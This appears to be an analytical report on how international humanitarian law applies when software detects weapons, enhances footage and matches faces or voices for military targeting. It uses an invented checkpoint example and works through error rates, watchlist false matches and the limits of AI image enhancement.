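# Human Judgement and the Law of War When Machines Identify Targets from Video, Voice and Inferred Intent

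## The law of targeting and the steps from camera to commander

Some armed forces use software to search video, sound and other surveillance data for people and things to attack. One program may look for weapons in video, another may compare a face or voice with stored recordings, and a third may estimate what somebody is about to do. Other software can combine the results into a score that ranks people by estimated danger. A human then looks at the result and decides whether to attack.

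International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs that decision and binds forces whatever technology they use. Its main text on targeting is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The Protocol predates the software by decades and contains no rule about it. Its duties fall on people, described in Article 57 as "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A detection, a match or a score is therefore evidence, and a person has to judge whether it is good enough.

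### The rules that govern identification

*Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977) starts from the principle of distinction. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Soldiers at a checkpoint who fire on an enemy because they feel threatened must therefore follow the same rules as a staff that plans a strike for weeks.

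Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few related categories, so there is no positive sign of civilian status for a camera to detect. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the person as a civilian, though lawyers dispute how much doubt is enough to require this. Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so their protection returns when they stop participating.

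Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. An enemy tank will nearly always meet this test, but a house meets it only in some circumstances, such as when troops are using it. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use.

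Article 41 forbids attacks on an enemy soldier or anyone else who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They are protected only if they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The prohibition applies if the attacker recognises, or should recognise, that a person is *hors de combat*. It therefore still applies to a commander whose software has no category for surrender.

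Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is neither civilian nor under special protection, and that they may lawfully attack it. This duty of target verification continues after the decision, because the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The United States objected mainly to Article 1(4), which extends the treaty to wars of national liberation, rather than to the rules on distinction. Apart from those wars, the Protocol covers only conflicts between states, whereas many recent wars have been between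 a state and an armed group.

Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, fills most of this gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to promote IHL, published a numbered list of customary rules in 2005. The footnotes of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) match the Protocol's provisions to that list. Distinction corresponds to Rules 1 and 7, direct participation to Rule 6, the definition of military objectives to Rule 8, and the protection of people who are out of the fight to Rule 47. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also list Rules 15 to 19, which cover precautions.

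The presumption of civilian status has the weakest basis in customary law. The ICRC places it under Rule 6, but in the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law contains any such presumption, according to a commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. Since the manual's 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, as another Lieber Institute post reports, though a footnote in the manual qualifies the presumption. The new text is closer to the Protocol, although the Protocol's presumption depends on whether there is doubt rather than on what the available information indicates.

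### Lawful targets

Members of a state's regular armed forces are lawful targets whatever they are doing, except for medics, chaplains and anyone out of the fight. If the camera can make out a uniform, that settles most of the question of whether the person is a lawful target.

It is harder to tell who belongs to an armed group, because many groups keep no public roll of members and wear no uniform. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, by the ICRC's legal adviser Melzer (2009), gives the ICRC's own reading of the law. It followed five meetings with 40 to 50 legal experts each, but the experts were not unanimous and the guidance binds no state. Under this reading, an armed group consists only of people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role of taking a direct part in hostilities. They are open to attack for as long as they hold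 that role, and everyone else around the group is a civilian.

Other tests allow more people to be targeted. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's approach with that of the US manual, under which a person who formally or functionally belongs to a hostile armed group may be attacked. In 2006 the Israeli High Court instead held, as Melzer recounts, that members of independent Palestinian groups were civilians, but that a civilian who makes such an organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts has no immunity during the rests between them.

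The choice of test matters to anyone who builds or uses a classifier. A man who only cooks for an insurgent group is a civilian under the ICRC's test but may be a lawful target under the American one. The ICRC's test treats the two sides unequally, since an army cook who is a member of the regular forces is a lawful target on any view. But a test of membership alone makes it easier to treat kinship, friendship or a shared address as proof of membership, and surveillance data show these connections best.

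A civilian outside any group loses protection only through a specific act, and Melzer gives three conditions that the act must meet together:

- It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that have protection from attack.
- The act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an integral part, must be likely to cause that harm directly.
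- Its specific design must be to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another.

The last condition is the hardest to see on film. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he does it for personal gain but is directly participating if he does it to help the enemy, and the footage could be identical. On the ICRC's reading, participation also includes preparing for the act and travelling to and from it, so a man on his way to an ambush is already participating.

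Proportionality is a later step that presupposes a lawful target, since no military advantage makes it lawful to aim at a protected civilian. The rule forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Misidentifying someone can also distort this comparison. Melzer notes that harm to civilians who are directly participating in hostilities does not count as civilian harm when an attacker strikes a military objective near them. The comparison may therefore leave out a bystander whom the software has wrongly marked as a fighter.

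### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and produces recommendations or rankings, but leaves the decision to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), a weapon that uses the output of decision-support software is not autonomous if a human makes the decision to attack. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on whether the system uses AI. It covers landmines but not an elaborate program for ranking suspects.

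The legal requirements differ accordingly. The user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who will trigger it, so the ICRC holds that the user must assess, before activation, whether every strike it might make would be lawful. A commander using a decision-support system can see a particular person on the screen and form a judgement about him. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack him unless something prevents it, while the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

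That probably makes decision support safer than autonomous weapons where a single error is concerned, but decision support can affect more of the targeting process. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and drawing up lists, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons act only in the third. Decision-support systems can contribute to any of them, and a program that sets priorities affects which people a commander considers. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the common view of such systems as benign aids. They argue from reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 that the systems have become part of how a force identifies, selects and nominates its targets.

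The border between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is not always firm in practice. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun add that a decision-support system in effect becomes an autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement among governments on what the term "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons.

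### The man near the checkpoint

An invented example shows how the rules apply when software identifies a target. A camera near a military checkpoint records a short clip at dusk. The picture is dim and blurred by heavy compression. A man is walking near the checkpoint with a long object in his hands, and the microphone picks up a few seconds of shouting. The Protocol applies to the war, and some of the enemy's fighters wear no uniform.

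The man in this clip could be a fighter on his way to attack the post, or a shopkeeper who has taken up a rifle for this one evening to attack it. The law permits the soldiers to attack either. He could also be an armed guard from a clinic, a farmer carrying a length of pipe and calling to his son, or a fighter holding out his rifle to surrender. The law forbids the soldiers to attack any of these three. Four of the five men have a rifle, but only two of those four are lawful targets.

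A rifle is thus a proxy feature, an observable sign that correlates with being a lawful target but does not itself make anyone one. Article 65(3) of the Protocol allows civil-defence workers to carry light weapons to keep order or defend themselves without losing their protection. The ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, an edition of the same treaty, contains a parallel rule in Article 13 for the staff of civilian medical units, who may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Carrying arms openly does have a legal consequence under Article 44(3), but it concerns whether a captured fighter keeps prisoner-of-war status.

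The clip passes through several steps between the camera and the commander, though real systems may merge, omit or reorder some of them. First the sensor records light and sound, and clean-up software brightens the frames and suppresses noise. A detector then searches the picture for weapons. Person recognition includes both identification, which in the narrow sense means deciding that the man is a particular known individual, and classification, which means deciding that he belongs to a category, such as members of an armed group. Voice analysis may try to establish who is speaking, what they are saying or what state they are in. Another program combines these results into a score. A threat score is the system's estimate of how dangerous a person or scene is, and an intent score is its estimate of how likely a hostile purpose is. A screen shows some or all of this to the person who makes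 the decision.

| Step | What it would claim about the man | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A man passed here at this time with something in his hands, and somebody shouted | None directly; this is the raw material for target verification (Art. 57) |
| Image and sound clean-up | With better light and less compression, he would have looked and sounded like this | Whether the evidence for verification is sound |
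| Weapon detection | The object is a rifle | Evidence on membership or direct participation (Arts. 43, 50, 51(3)) |
| Person recognition | He is a certain known individual, or he is one of the enemy's fighters | Civilian or not (Arts. 43, 50) |
| Voice analysis | This is whose voice it is, these are the words, and he sounds agitated | Status, if it names him; participation, if he is giving orders; surrender, if he is offering it (Art. 41) |
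| Combination | The voice, the face and the object belong to the same man | Whether doubt about his status remains (Art. 50) |
| Score | He is dangerous, or he means to attack | None by itself; at most evidence of direct participation (Art. 51(3)) |
| Display | These are the facts that matter about him | Whether the commander has what verification requires (Art. 57) |
| Human decision | The soldiers may lawfully attack him | All of the above, then proportionality (Arts. 51(5), 57) |
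| Attack | He is still the man whom the commander judged, and nothing relevant has changed | Surrender or injury (Art. 41); the duty to cancel or suspend (Art. 57) |

The claims in the table are of different kinds, but a screen can present them all in the same format, as a label with a percentage beside it. A soldier could settle whether the object is a rifle by walking up to the man. Whether he belongs to the enemy's forces depends on his role and his ties to other people, which a few seconds of film cannot show. A claim about what he intends to do is even further from what the camera recorded, and "intent" has more than one meaning in law.

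The score does not correspond to any rule in the Protocol, because no article makes a person a lawful target for being dangerous. Article 41 protects a man who is surrendering, however threatening he looked a minute before. The ICRC observes that, to sensors, a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. Its example concerns autonomous weapons, but the sensor data would be no clearer for a program that only advises. If the man near the checkpoint makes such a movement after the commander has decided, the score on the screen will predate it, and the soldiers who can see him may be the only ones able to stop the attack.

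## Finding a weapon in poor footage

The simplest question about the man near the checkpoint is whether he is holding a rifle or a pipe, because it concerns a physical object in front of the camera. The clip may still be too poor to show which it is, and software that sharpens the picture can make the answer look clearer than it is.

### Pixels on the object

How much detail a picture can show of an object depends mainly on how many pixels cover it. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 115 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres, so each metre of the scene gets about 17 pixels. A rifle 90 centimetres long, held side-on, is 15 pixels long. Its magazine covers about three pixels by one, and its barrel is narrower than a single pixel. At 25 metres the same rifle would be 60 pixels long, and at 200 metres only seven or eight.

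Dusk, movement and compression remove more detail. In low light the sensor collects less signal, so random noise makes up a larger share of each pixel's value. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A hand swinging at two metres per second travels nearly seven centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, enough to merge a magazine with the fingers beside it. Video compression then discards fine variation within small blocks of the picture.

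Recognition accuracy can fall steeply with distance. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (Nascimento, Lima and colleagues, 2025) compared near and distant images of the same number plates, filmed in daylight on a Brazilian road. The plates were typically 67 to 100 pixels wide in the near images and 35 to 49 in the distant ones. A leading character-reading program got every character right on 85.2% of the near plates and 2.2% of the distant ones. A plate is easier to recognise than a rifle because it is flat, has a fixed format and is designed to be read.

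### Many scenes, one frame

Engineers describe the loss of detail in footage with the model y = D(x) + n, where x is the scene in full detail, D is everything that blurs and shrinks it, n is noise, and y is the recorded frame. For faces in surveillance footage, *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) writes D as blurring followed by shrinking, and treats both the blur and the noise as unknown.

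Nobody can run D backwards. Suppose it replaces each four-by-four block of pixels with the block's average. A recorded value of 100 could then come from 16 pixels of 100 each, or from eight pixels of 50 and eight of 150. There are 12,870 ways to arrange the pixels in the second case, and all of them give the same recorded value. Noise adds more candidates, because a block that averages 98 may also be recorded as 100.

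Now take two sharp scenes, R with a rifle and P with a pipe, that would both produce the frame y. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them:

p(R | y) / p(P | y) = [p(y | R) / p(y | P)] × [p(R) / p(P)]

If both scenes are equally likely to produce the frame, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds depend only on how common rifles and pipes were to begin with. For restoration software, that means in its training data. If men in that posture held nine rifles for every pipe in the training images, an ideal program of this kind would draw a rifle about nine times out of ten, regardless of what this man is carrying.

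Super-resolution software turns a small image into a larger, more detailed one. *Hallucination Score* (2025) explains that older programs learned to minimise the average pixel error, which is best done by averaging all the possible detailed images, and that the result looks blurry. Generative programs instead pick one possible image and draw it sharply, so the viewer loses the blur that showed the details were uncertain. They can add a magazine or a pistol grip because rifles in their training data had them.

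A recorded frame leaves some uncertainty about the true image that no method can remove, and *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves that perfect realism at least doubles it. The paper measures uncertainty by the spread of the error between the restored image and the true one, using a quantity from information theory called entropy power. The doubling is easiest to see for a single bell-shaped quantity, where entropy power equals variance. The truth differs from the average candidate by an error with variance v. A perfectly realistic program draws its own candidate from the same distribution, which adds an independent deviation with variance v, so the total is 2v.

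### Invented detail

Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, shrank 90 photographs from 512 pixels square to 128 and restored them with six generative methods. They then asked 200 people to compare the 540 results with the originals and rate them for lost, altered or invented content. The usual measures of image quality correlated only weakly with these ratings. PSNR, which measures pixel error, had a rank correlation of 0.16, and no ordinary similarity or quality score exceeded 0.28. The paper's own measure, which asks a vision-language model the same questions about the original and restored images, reached 0.62. But it requires the original sharp image, which nobody at a checkpoint has.

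Enhancement can still be useful. When Nascimento and colleagues applied the best of five super-resolution programs to their distant plates, the share that the reading program got completely right rose from 2.2% to 29.9%. The enhancer used learned patterns of how plates look to make faint traces readable. Combining five frames of each plate raised the share to 42.3%. This further gain had a different source, because each frame is a new measurement of the same plate. The enhanced images looked sharper than the originals, but the reading program still made at least one mistake on most plates.

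In January 2026, immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed a nurse, Alex Pretti, and an image then spread online that appeared to show him with a handgun in his right hand. Briceño (2026) reported in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* that videos of the incident show a phone in that hand. The image carried the hidden watermark of Google's AI tool Gemini and may have come from a request to "enhance" a frame of the footage. Pretti was armed, but an officer took his gun from his belt holster, not from his hand.

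The same picture showed an officer without a head, but a US senator's staff still displayed it on the Senate floor. The office told AFP, in a story carried by Energy Daily, that it had not realised anyone had edited the picture.

### Enhanced images as evidence

The leading American ruling on AI-enhanced images is *State v. Puloka*, a triple-murder case in Washington state that Resch describes in *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The defence wanted to show the jury a ten-second phone video that its expert had sharpened with an AI tool. A forensic analyst testified for the prosecution that the tool had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16 and had added and removed information. In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced version, and the jury saw the original. The judge found that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method and that it used "opaque methods to represent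 what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

This was one trial court, but Resch knew of no published US decision that approved such video as trial evidence. American courts also lack clear guidelines for video evidence of any kind, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025).

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, whose guidance the Puloka analyst relied on, warns that enlarging an image adds no detail that the recording lacked. Its *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2023) gives a "weapon in hands" as an example of an object so small that ordinary smoothing can distort its shape. For such objects it suggests nearest-neighbour enlargement, which only repeats the recorded pixels. It advises caution with machine-learning methods because an examiner may be unable to establish what the method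 did or repeat it.

NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) permits generative enhancement of face images only with "extreme caution" and requires examiners to judge any possible match against the original image. In one example, a search with the original security-camera frame returned the right person with a low score, while a search with the enhanced frame did not return that person.

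Commanders must still verify targets, even though no such rule of evidence binds them. A system that has enhanced a frame must have had the original, and showing the two side by side takes almost no extra effort. A screen that shows only the enhanced frame would therefore be hard to defend.

### How a weapon detector works

A weapon detector is a neural network trained on images in which people have drawn a box round every weapon. For each new frame, it outputs its own boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The screen shows only the boxes that score above a threshold set by the user. Unless somebody has checked the scores against outcomes, users cannot assume that nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a weapon.

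Testers compare the detector's boxes with those that people drew. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with a true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The main measures are these:

- Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- Recall is the share of the real weapons that it found: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
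- Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. Mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all the classes of object, such as guns and knives.

A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. *Firearm Detection and Segmentation Using an Ensemble of Semantic Neural Networks* (Egiazarov, Zennaro and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that left this choice to the user. Four small networks were used to detect the barrel, magazine, stock and receiver of an AR-15 rifle, and the user decided how many parts should trigger an alarm. The barrel network recognised 99 of 100 barrels but also flagged 46 of 100 images that contained none. A barrel is a plain tube, so an alarm that needs only one part would be poor at telling a rifle from a farmer's pipe.

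Recent scores are much higher. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reached a precision of 94.3%, a recall of 90.2% and an mAP of 0.943 on 2,191 images not used in training. However, precision depends on the mix of images, and four-fifths of these contained a weapon. If each of those 1,747 images held exactly one, the detector found about 1,576 weapons and drew about 95 false boxes. If only one image in a hundred had held a weapon and the detector had still drawn 95 false boxes, it would have found about 20 weapons, and its precision would have been 17%. The full system requires a detection to persist over several frames, which should remove some false alarms.

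### Body pose as a clue

A person's body covers many more pixels than the weapon they hold, so the posture of someone aiming a pistol is recognisable even when the pistol is a smudge. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues, 2020) uses posture to improve a detector. The software locates 25 points on each body, such as the neck, elbows and wrists, and cuts out the region round each hand. One network takes the hand region as input, another takes a stick figure of the posture, and a final layer combines their outputs.

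On 300 images with 297 handguns, adding posture to the detector raised recall from 73.7% to 83.8% and lowered precision from 97.3% to 91.9%. It found 30 more handguns and made about 16 more false detections. It could find a handgun almost completely hidden from view, because the shooting stance was clear. The researchers also halved the image size to imitate distance. The average precision of YOLOv3, a standard detector of the time that used appearance alone, fell from 61 to 47. The detector with posture scored 88, slightly above its 84 on the full-size images.

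But one of the new false detections was of a person who held an object other than a gun in the right hand and stood somewhat like a shooter. The network had learned to associate that posture with guns because people who stood that way in its training images usually had them. Many of those images came from shooting practice and a video game. People also hold drills, cameras and phones out in front of them, and a farmer with a pipe on his shoulder may look much like a soldier with a rifle. A posture is evidence of a weapon only to the extent that it is less common among unarmed people than among armed ones.

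This also affects how much weight a reviewer should give to agreement between clues. If the man's stance helped produce the box on the screen, a commander who then treats the stance as a further sign of threat has counted the same evidence twice.

### Small objects and unfamiliar cameras

Very small objects remain difficult to detect in 2026. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested a detector for drones in flight, which, like weapons in poor footage, can appear as only a few pixels against a busy background. Cutting each frame into overlapping tiles instead of shrinking it reduced the share of very small drones that the detector missed from 74% to 43%, but raised the share of flags that were wrong from 24% to 43%. Detection of large drones also got worse, because the tile borders cut through them.

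Super-resolution before detection has a mixed record. A 2019 satellite study, summarised in *When Bigger is Worse* (2026), found that mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.11 as the ground covered by one pixel grew from 30 centimetres to 4.8 metres. Artificially sharpening the 30-centimetre images to 15 centimetres improved mAP by 13 to 36%. But *Adaptive and Detection-Aware Super-Resolution for Small Object Detection* (2026) warns that an enhancer can score better on image quality while changing local shapes in ways that harm detection. It proposes training the enhancer to preserve the features the detector relies on. This may well improve detection, but it does not guarantee that the added detail is real.

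A larger problem for a military user is footage from cameras and places that the training data did not cover. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues also tested their detectors on 300 security-camera images from a separate collection. Average precision fell from 61 to 20 for YOLOv3, and from 84 to 35 for the detector that also used posture. That detector missed about two-thirds of the handguns, though its precision stayed at 90%. Most of the boxes it drew were therefore correct, but the absence of a box was weak evidence that no handgun was present.

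Those detectors have been superseded, and current ones do far better on familiar kinds of image, but it is less clear that they have closed this gap. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) still questions whether the widely used types of detector are robust in harder real-world scenes. One of the plate enhancers that Nascimento and colleagues tested had reached 93.9% recognition on artificially degraded images, according to its developers. A reimplementation of it reached 19.6% on real distant plates, though these were also of a different national type.

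The training data help to explain such drops. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) draws on a database of firearms in films, AI-generated images, and pictures from the web with security-camera backgrounds. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) found that public weapon datasets poorly represent Indian public places, and its developers filmed 15 scenes with a smartphone to add blunt weapons. A force that deploys a detector abroad faces the same difficulty with local clothing, tools and weapons. It also needs many images of the harmless things that people there carry, because a network trained on few images of irrigation pipes may mistake one for a rifle.

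If a rifle and a pipe would produce the same frame, no model, however good, can tell them apart from that frame alone. A second camera, a longer look or a soldier with binoculars might distinguish them, and where there is time for one of these, it is the kind of feasible precaution that Article 57 requires.

### What a correct detection proves in law

Where many civilians carry arms, even a correctly identified rifle is only a proxy and does not establish the carrier's legal status. Four men could walk past a checkpoint with the same model of rifle, and the software could give all four the same box and confidence score, even if their legal status differed.

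A private guard outside a warehouse is a civilian, and keeping looters away is not direct participation in hostilities. On the ICRC's reading, he would lose his protection if he defended a military objective against the enemy, so his protection depends on what he is guarding and against whom. A farmer who carries a rifle against thieves or wild animals meets none of Melzer's three conditions, but the rifle would look the same if he were on his way to fire on the post.

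Police officers are a harder case. They are generally civilians, although they carry weapons and wear uniforms that a classifier could easily mistake for military ones. But a state may incorporate an armed police force into its armed forces, in which case Article 43(3) of the Protocol requires it to notify the other parties to the conflict. An officer's status may therefore depend on a law or a diplomatic notice, which video of the officer would not show.

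Only a fighter is a lawful target because of his status, whether or not he is carrying a rifle. He remains a target when he puts the rifle down to eat, but not when he holds it out in surrender.

If 100 men with rifles pass the post in a week and ten of them are fighters, a perfect weapon detector will correctly flag all 100. Ninety of those men are not fighters, and the soldiers may not attack them just for carrying a rifle.

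Few farmers own a mortar or an anti-tank missile launcher, so a clear detection of one can be stronger evidence about the person carrying it than detection of an ordinary rifle. If a man is carrying a rifle, the soldiers still have to find out who he is or what he is doing with it.

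## Identifying a person by face, body or voice

Soldiers trying to identify a man near a checkpoint may have software that compares his face, walk or voice with stored recordings. This is identification in the narrow sense, and it works only for people whose recordings the force already holds.

### Embeddings and thresholds

A face recognition program finds the face in a picture, rotates and crops it to a standard position, and passes it to a neural network. The network outputs a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, with many of each person, so that two photographs of the same person usually give similar embeddings and photographs of different people do not. Gait programs do the same with a sequence of body outlines, and voice programs with a stretch of sound.

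A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If an embedding had only two numbers, comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (0.8, 0.6) would give a score of 0.96, while comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (0.8, −0.6) would give 0. The system's owner chooses a threshold, and the program reports a match when the score reaches it. As with a weapon detector, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses.

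Every developer scores matches on a different scale, and the score is not the probability of a match. Patrick Grother works at NIST, the US standards agency, which runs large public tests of face recognition. His *Face Recognition* (2026) compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent program scored the pair at 6,803.72 and another at 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because on each program fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score as high as this pair did. Two programs from 2014 failed to match the same photographs.

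A match score means little without the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold for a match. Even a very low false match rate can produce many false matches if the program makes enough comparisons.

### Searching a watchlist

A one-to-one comparison tests a single claim, such as that the man at the barrier is the man on his identity card. A watchlist search compares him with everyone on the list, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is m and the comparisons are independent, someone who is not on a list of N people has this chance of matching at least one of them:

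1 − (1 − m)^N, which is close to N × m while the result is small

Multiplying this by the number of people scanned gives the expected number of wrong flags. The table shows the result for 200,000 people, none of whom is on the list. According to Grother, Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for unlocking a phone with Face ID.

| People on the list | Wrong flags if m is 1 in 1,000,000 | Wrong flags if m is 1 in 100,000 |
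|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,990 |
| 10,000 | 1,990 | 19,030 |
| 100,000 | 19,030 | 126,400 |

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people on a list also pass the cameras and the program finds 45 of them. At the lower false match rate, it flags 245 people, and 200 of them (82%) are not on the list. This share is high despite a false positive rate of only 0.1% because so few of the people who pass the cameras are on the list.

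These numbers are easy to get wrong. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, warns of the danger in war using a crowd of 200,000 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, but puts the number of people wrongly flagged at 2,000 instead of 200. Andersin also cites a 2018 report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch for a "false recognition rate" of 95% in British police use. This must be the share of flags that were wrong, since a system that flagged 95% of passers-by would be useless.

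Not all real programs follow the formula. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that some adjust their scores to the list as a whole, which can keep the false positive rate roughly flat as the list grows. Errors are also not independent. A man who looks like someone on the list may trigger the same false match at every checkpoint he passes, so three such matches are not three separate pieces of evidence.

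Police investigators have often used no threshold. Their program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, and a reviewer checks them. If the person in the picture is not in the database, all eight are wrong and the reviewer must reject them all. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match. Police held one of the nine, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

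### Differences between groups

False match rates vary widely with sex, age and origin, even with good frontal photographs. Grother gives one program's rates for men aged 20 to 35, all at the same threshold. The program falsely matched two different men in about one comparison in 24,000 when both were born in Poland, one in 6,000 when both were born in Iraq, and one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. For Nigerian women over 65, its rate was about one in 72, according to NIST.

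NIST uses a hypothetical watchlist of 20,000 women and 80,000 men to show how unequal false match rates affect a search. The program in the example falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in ten million, and it never matches a woman with a man. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on the list walk past a camera, it wrongly flags about 200 of the women and eight of the men, even though women make up only a fifth of the list.

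How much false positive rates differ between groups depends heavily on the program. In NIST's test, one program's false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, partly because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women. With another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of the Eastern European women. NIST advises owners to test the system they will use and to set the threshold for the group with the highest rate. A force that relies on the developer's default threshold abroad may get far more false matches than it expects.

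### Distance, height and blur

Face recognition is now very accurate when the picture is good enough. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten programs. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, for later photographs of him, including one in full profile. Ageing still causes misses, most of all for people who were children in the stored picture. A 2024 program searching a database of 1.6 million people missed 22.3% of men whose stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. A watchlist that relies on old identity photographs of boys will therefore miss many of them as young men.

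These results hold for images within certain limits on blur, lighting, angle and resolution, which Grother calls a "capture envelope". The checkpoint clip is probably outside these limits. With the camera described in the previous section, a face 15 centimetres wide is 25 pixels wide in the image at 10 metres and only two or three at 100 metres.

Grother shows that a very poor picture can produce a false match instead of the safer result, no match. In an example with an image of only 32 by 24 pixels, two different people received a high similarity score. False matches also became more common as faces turned away from the camera. NIST is more cautious about how poor pictures affect the gaps between groups, which may widen or narrow depending on the program. Grother recommends keeping very poor pictures out of the network. Super-resolution is no substitute, because the network might then compare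 invented details.

Long lenses put more pixels on a distant face, but heat and wind between the camera and the face distort the picture. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funds work on this problem through its BRIAR programme. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), the programme aims to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, and from watchtowers or drones that look down at angles of more than 20 degrees. The survey calls identification from the air very challenging, even for humans.

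When the face is hidden or too small, body shape and gait may still be visible. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) combines face, body shape and gait, and uses BRIAR recordings made from up to 1,000 metres away and at elevation angles of up to 50 degrees. Some of its tests restrict the use of the face, so the system must rely more on body shape and gait.

A person's gait changes with shoes, slopes, injuries and loads, and carrying a long object in both hands alters how the arms swing. States hold photographs of most adults but film of very few people walking, so a force could identify by gait only people it had already filmed walking and named. Gait may be more useful for following an unnamed person from one camera to the next.

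### Recognising a voice

Researchers usually summarise a speaker recognition program's accuracy by its equal error rate. A rate of 5% means that, when they set the threshold so that the two error rates are equal, the program wrongly rejects five in 100 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and wrongly accepts five in 100 pairs from different speakers.

That figure describes one-to-one comparisons and is a poor guide to searching a list. If the comparisons were independent, a stranger would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of matching at least one voice on a list of 100 at the same threshold. With an equal error rate of 1%, the chance would still be 63%. Anyone who searches a list of voices must therefore set a much higher threshold and accept more misses.

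The few seconds of shouting at the checkpoint are poorly suited to such a search. A short clip contains only some of the sounds of a language, so the embedding depends more on what the man happened to say. Shouting also raises the pitch and alters the vowels, while the stored sample is probably ordinary speech.

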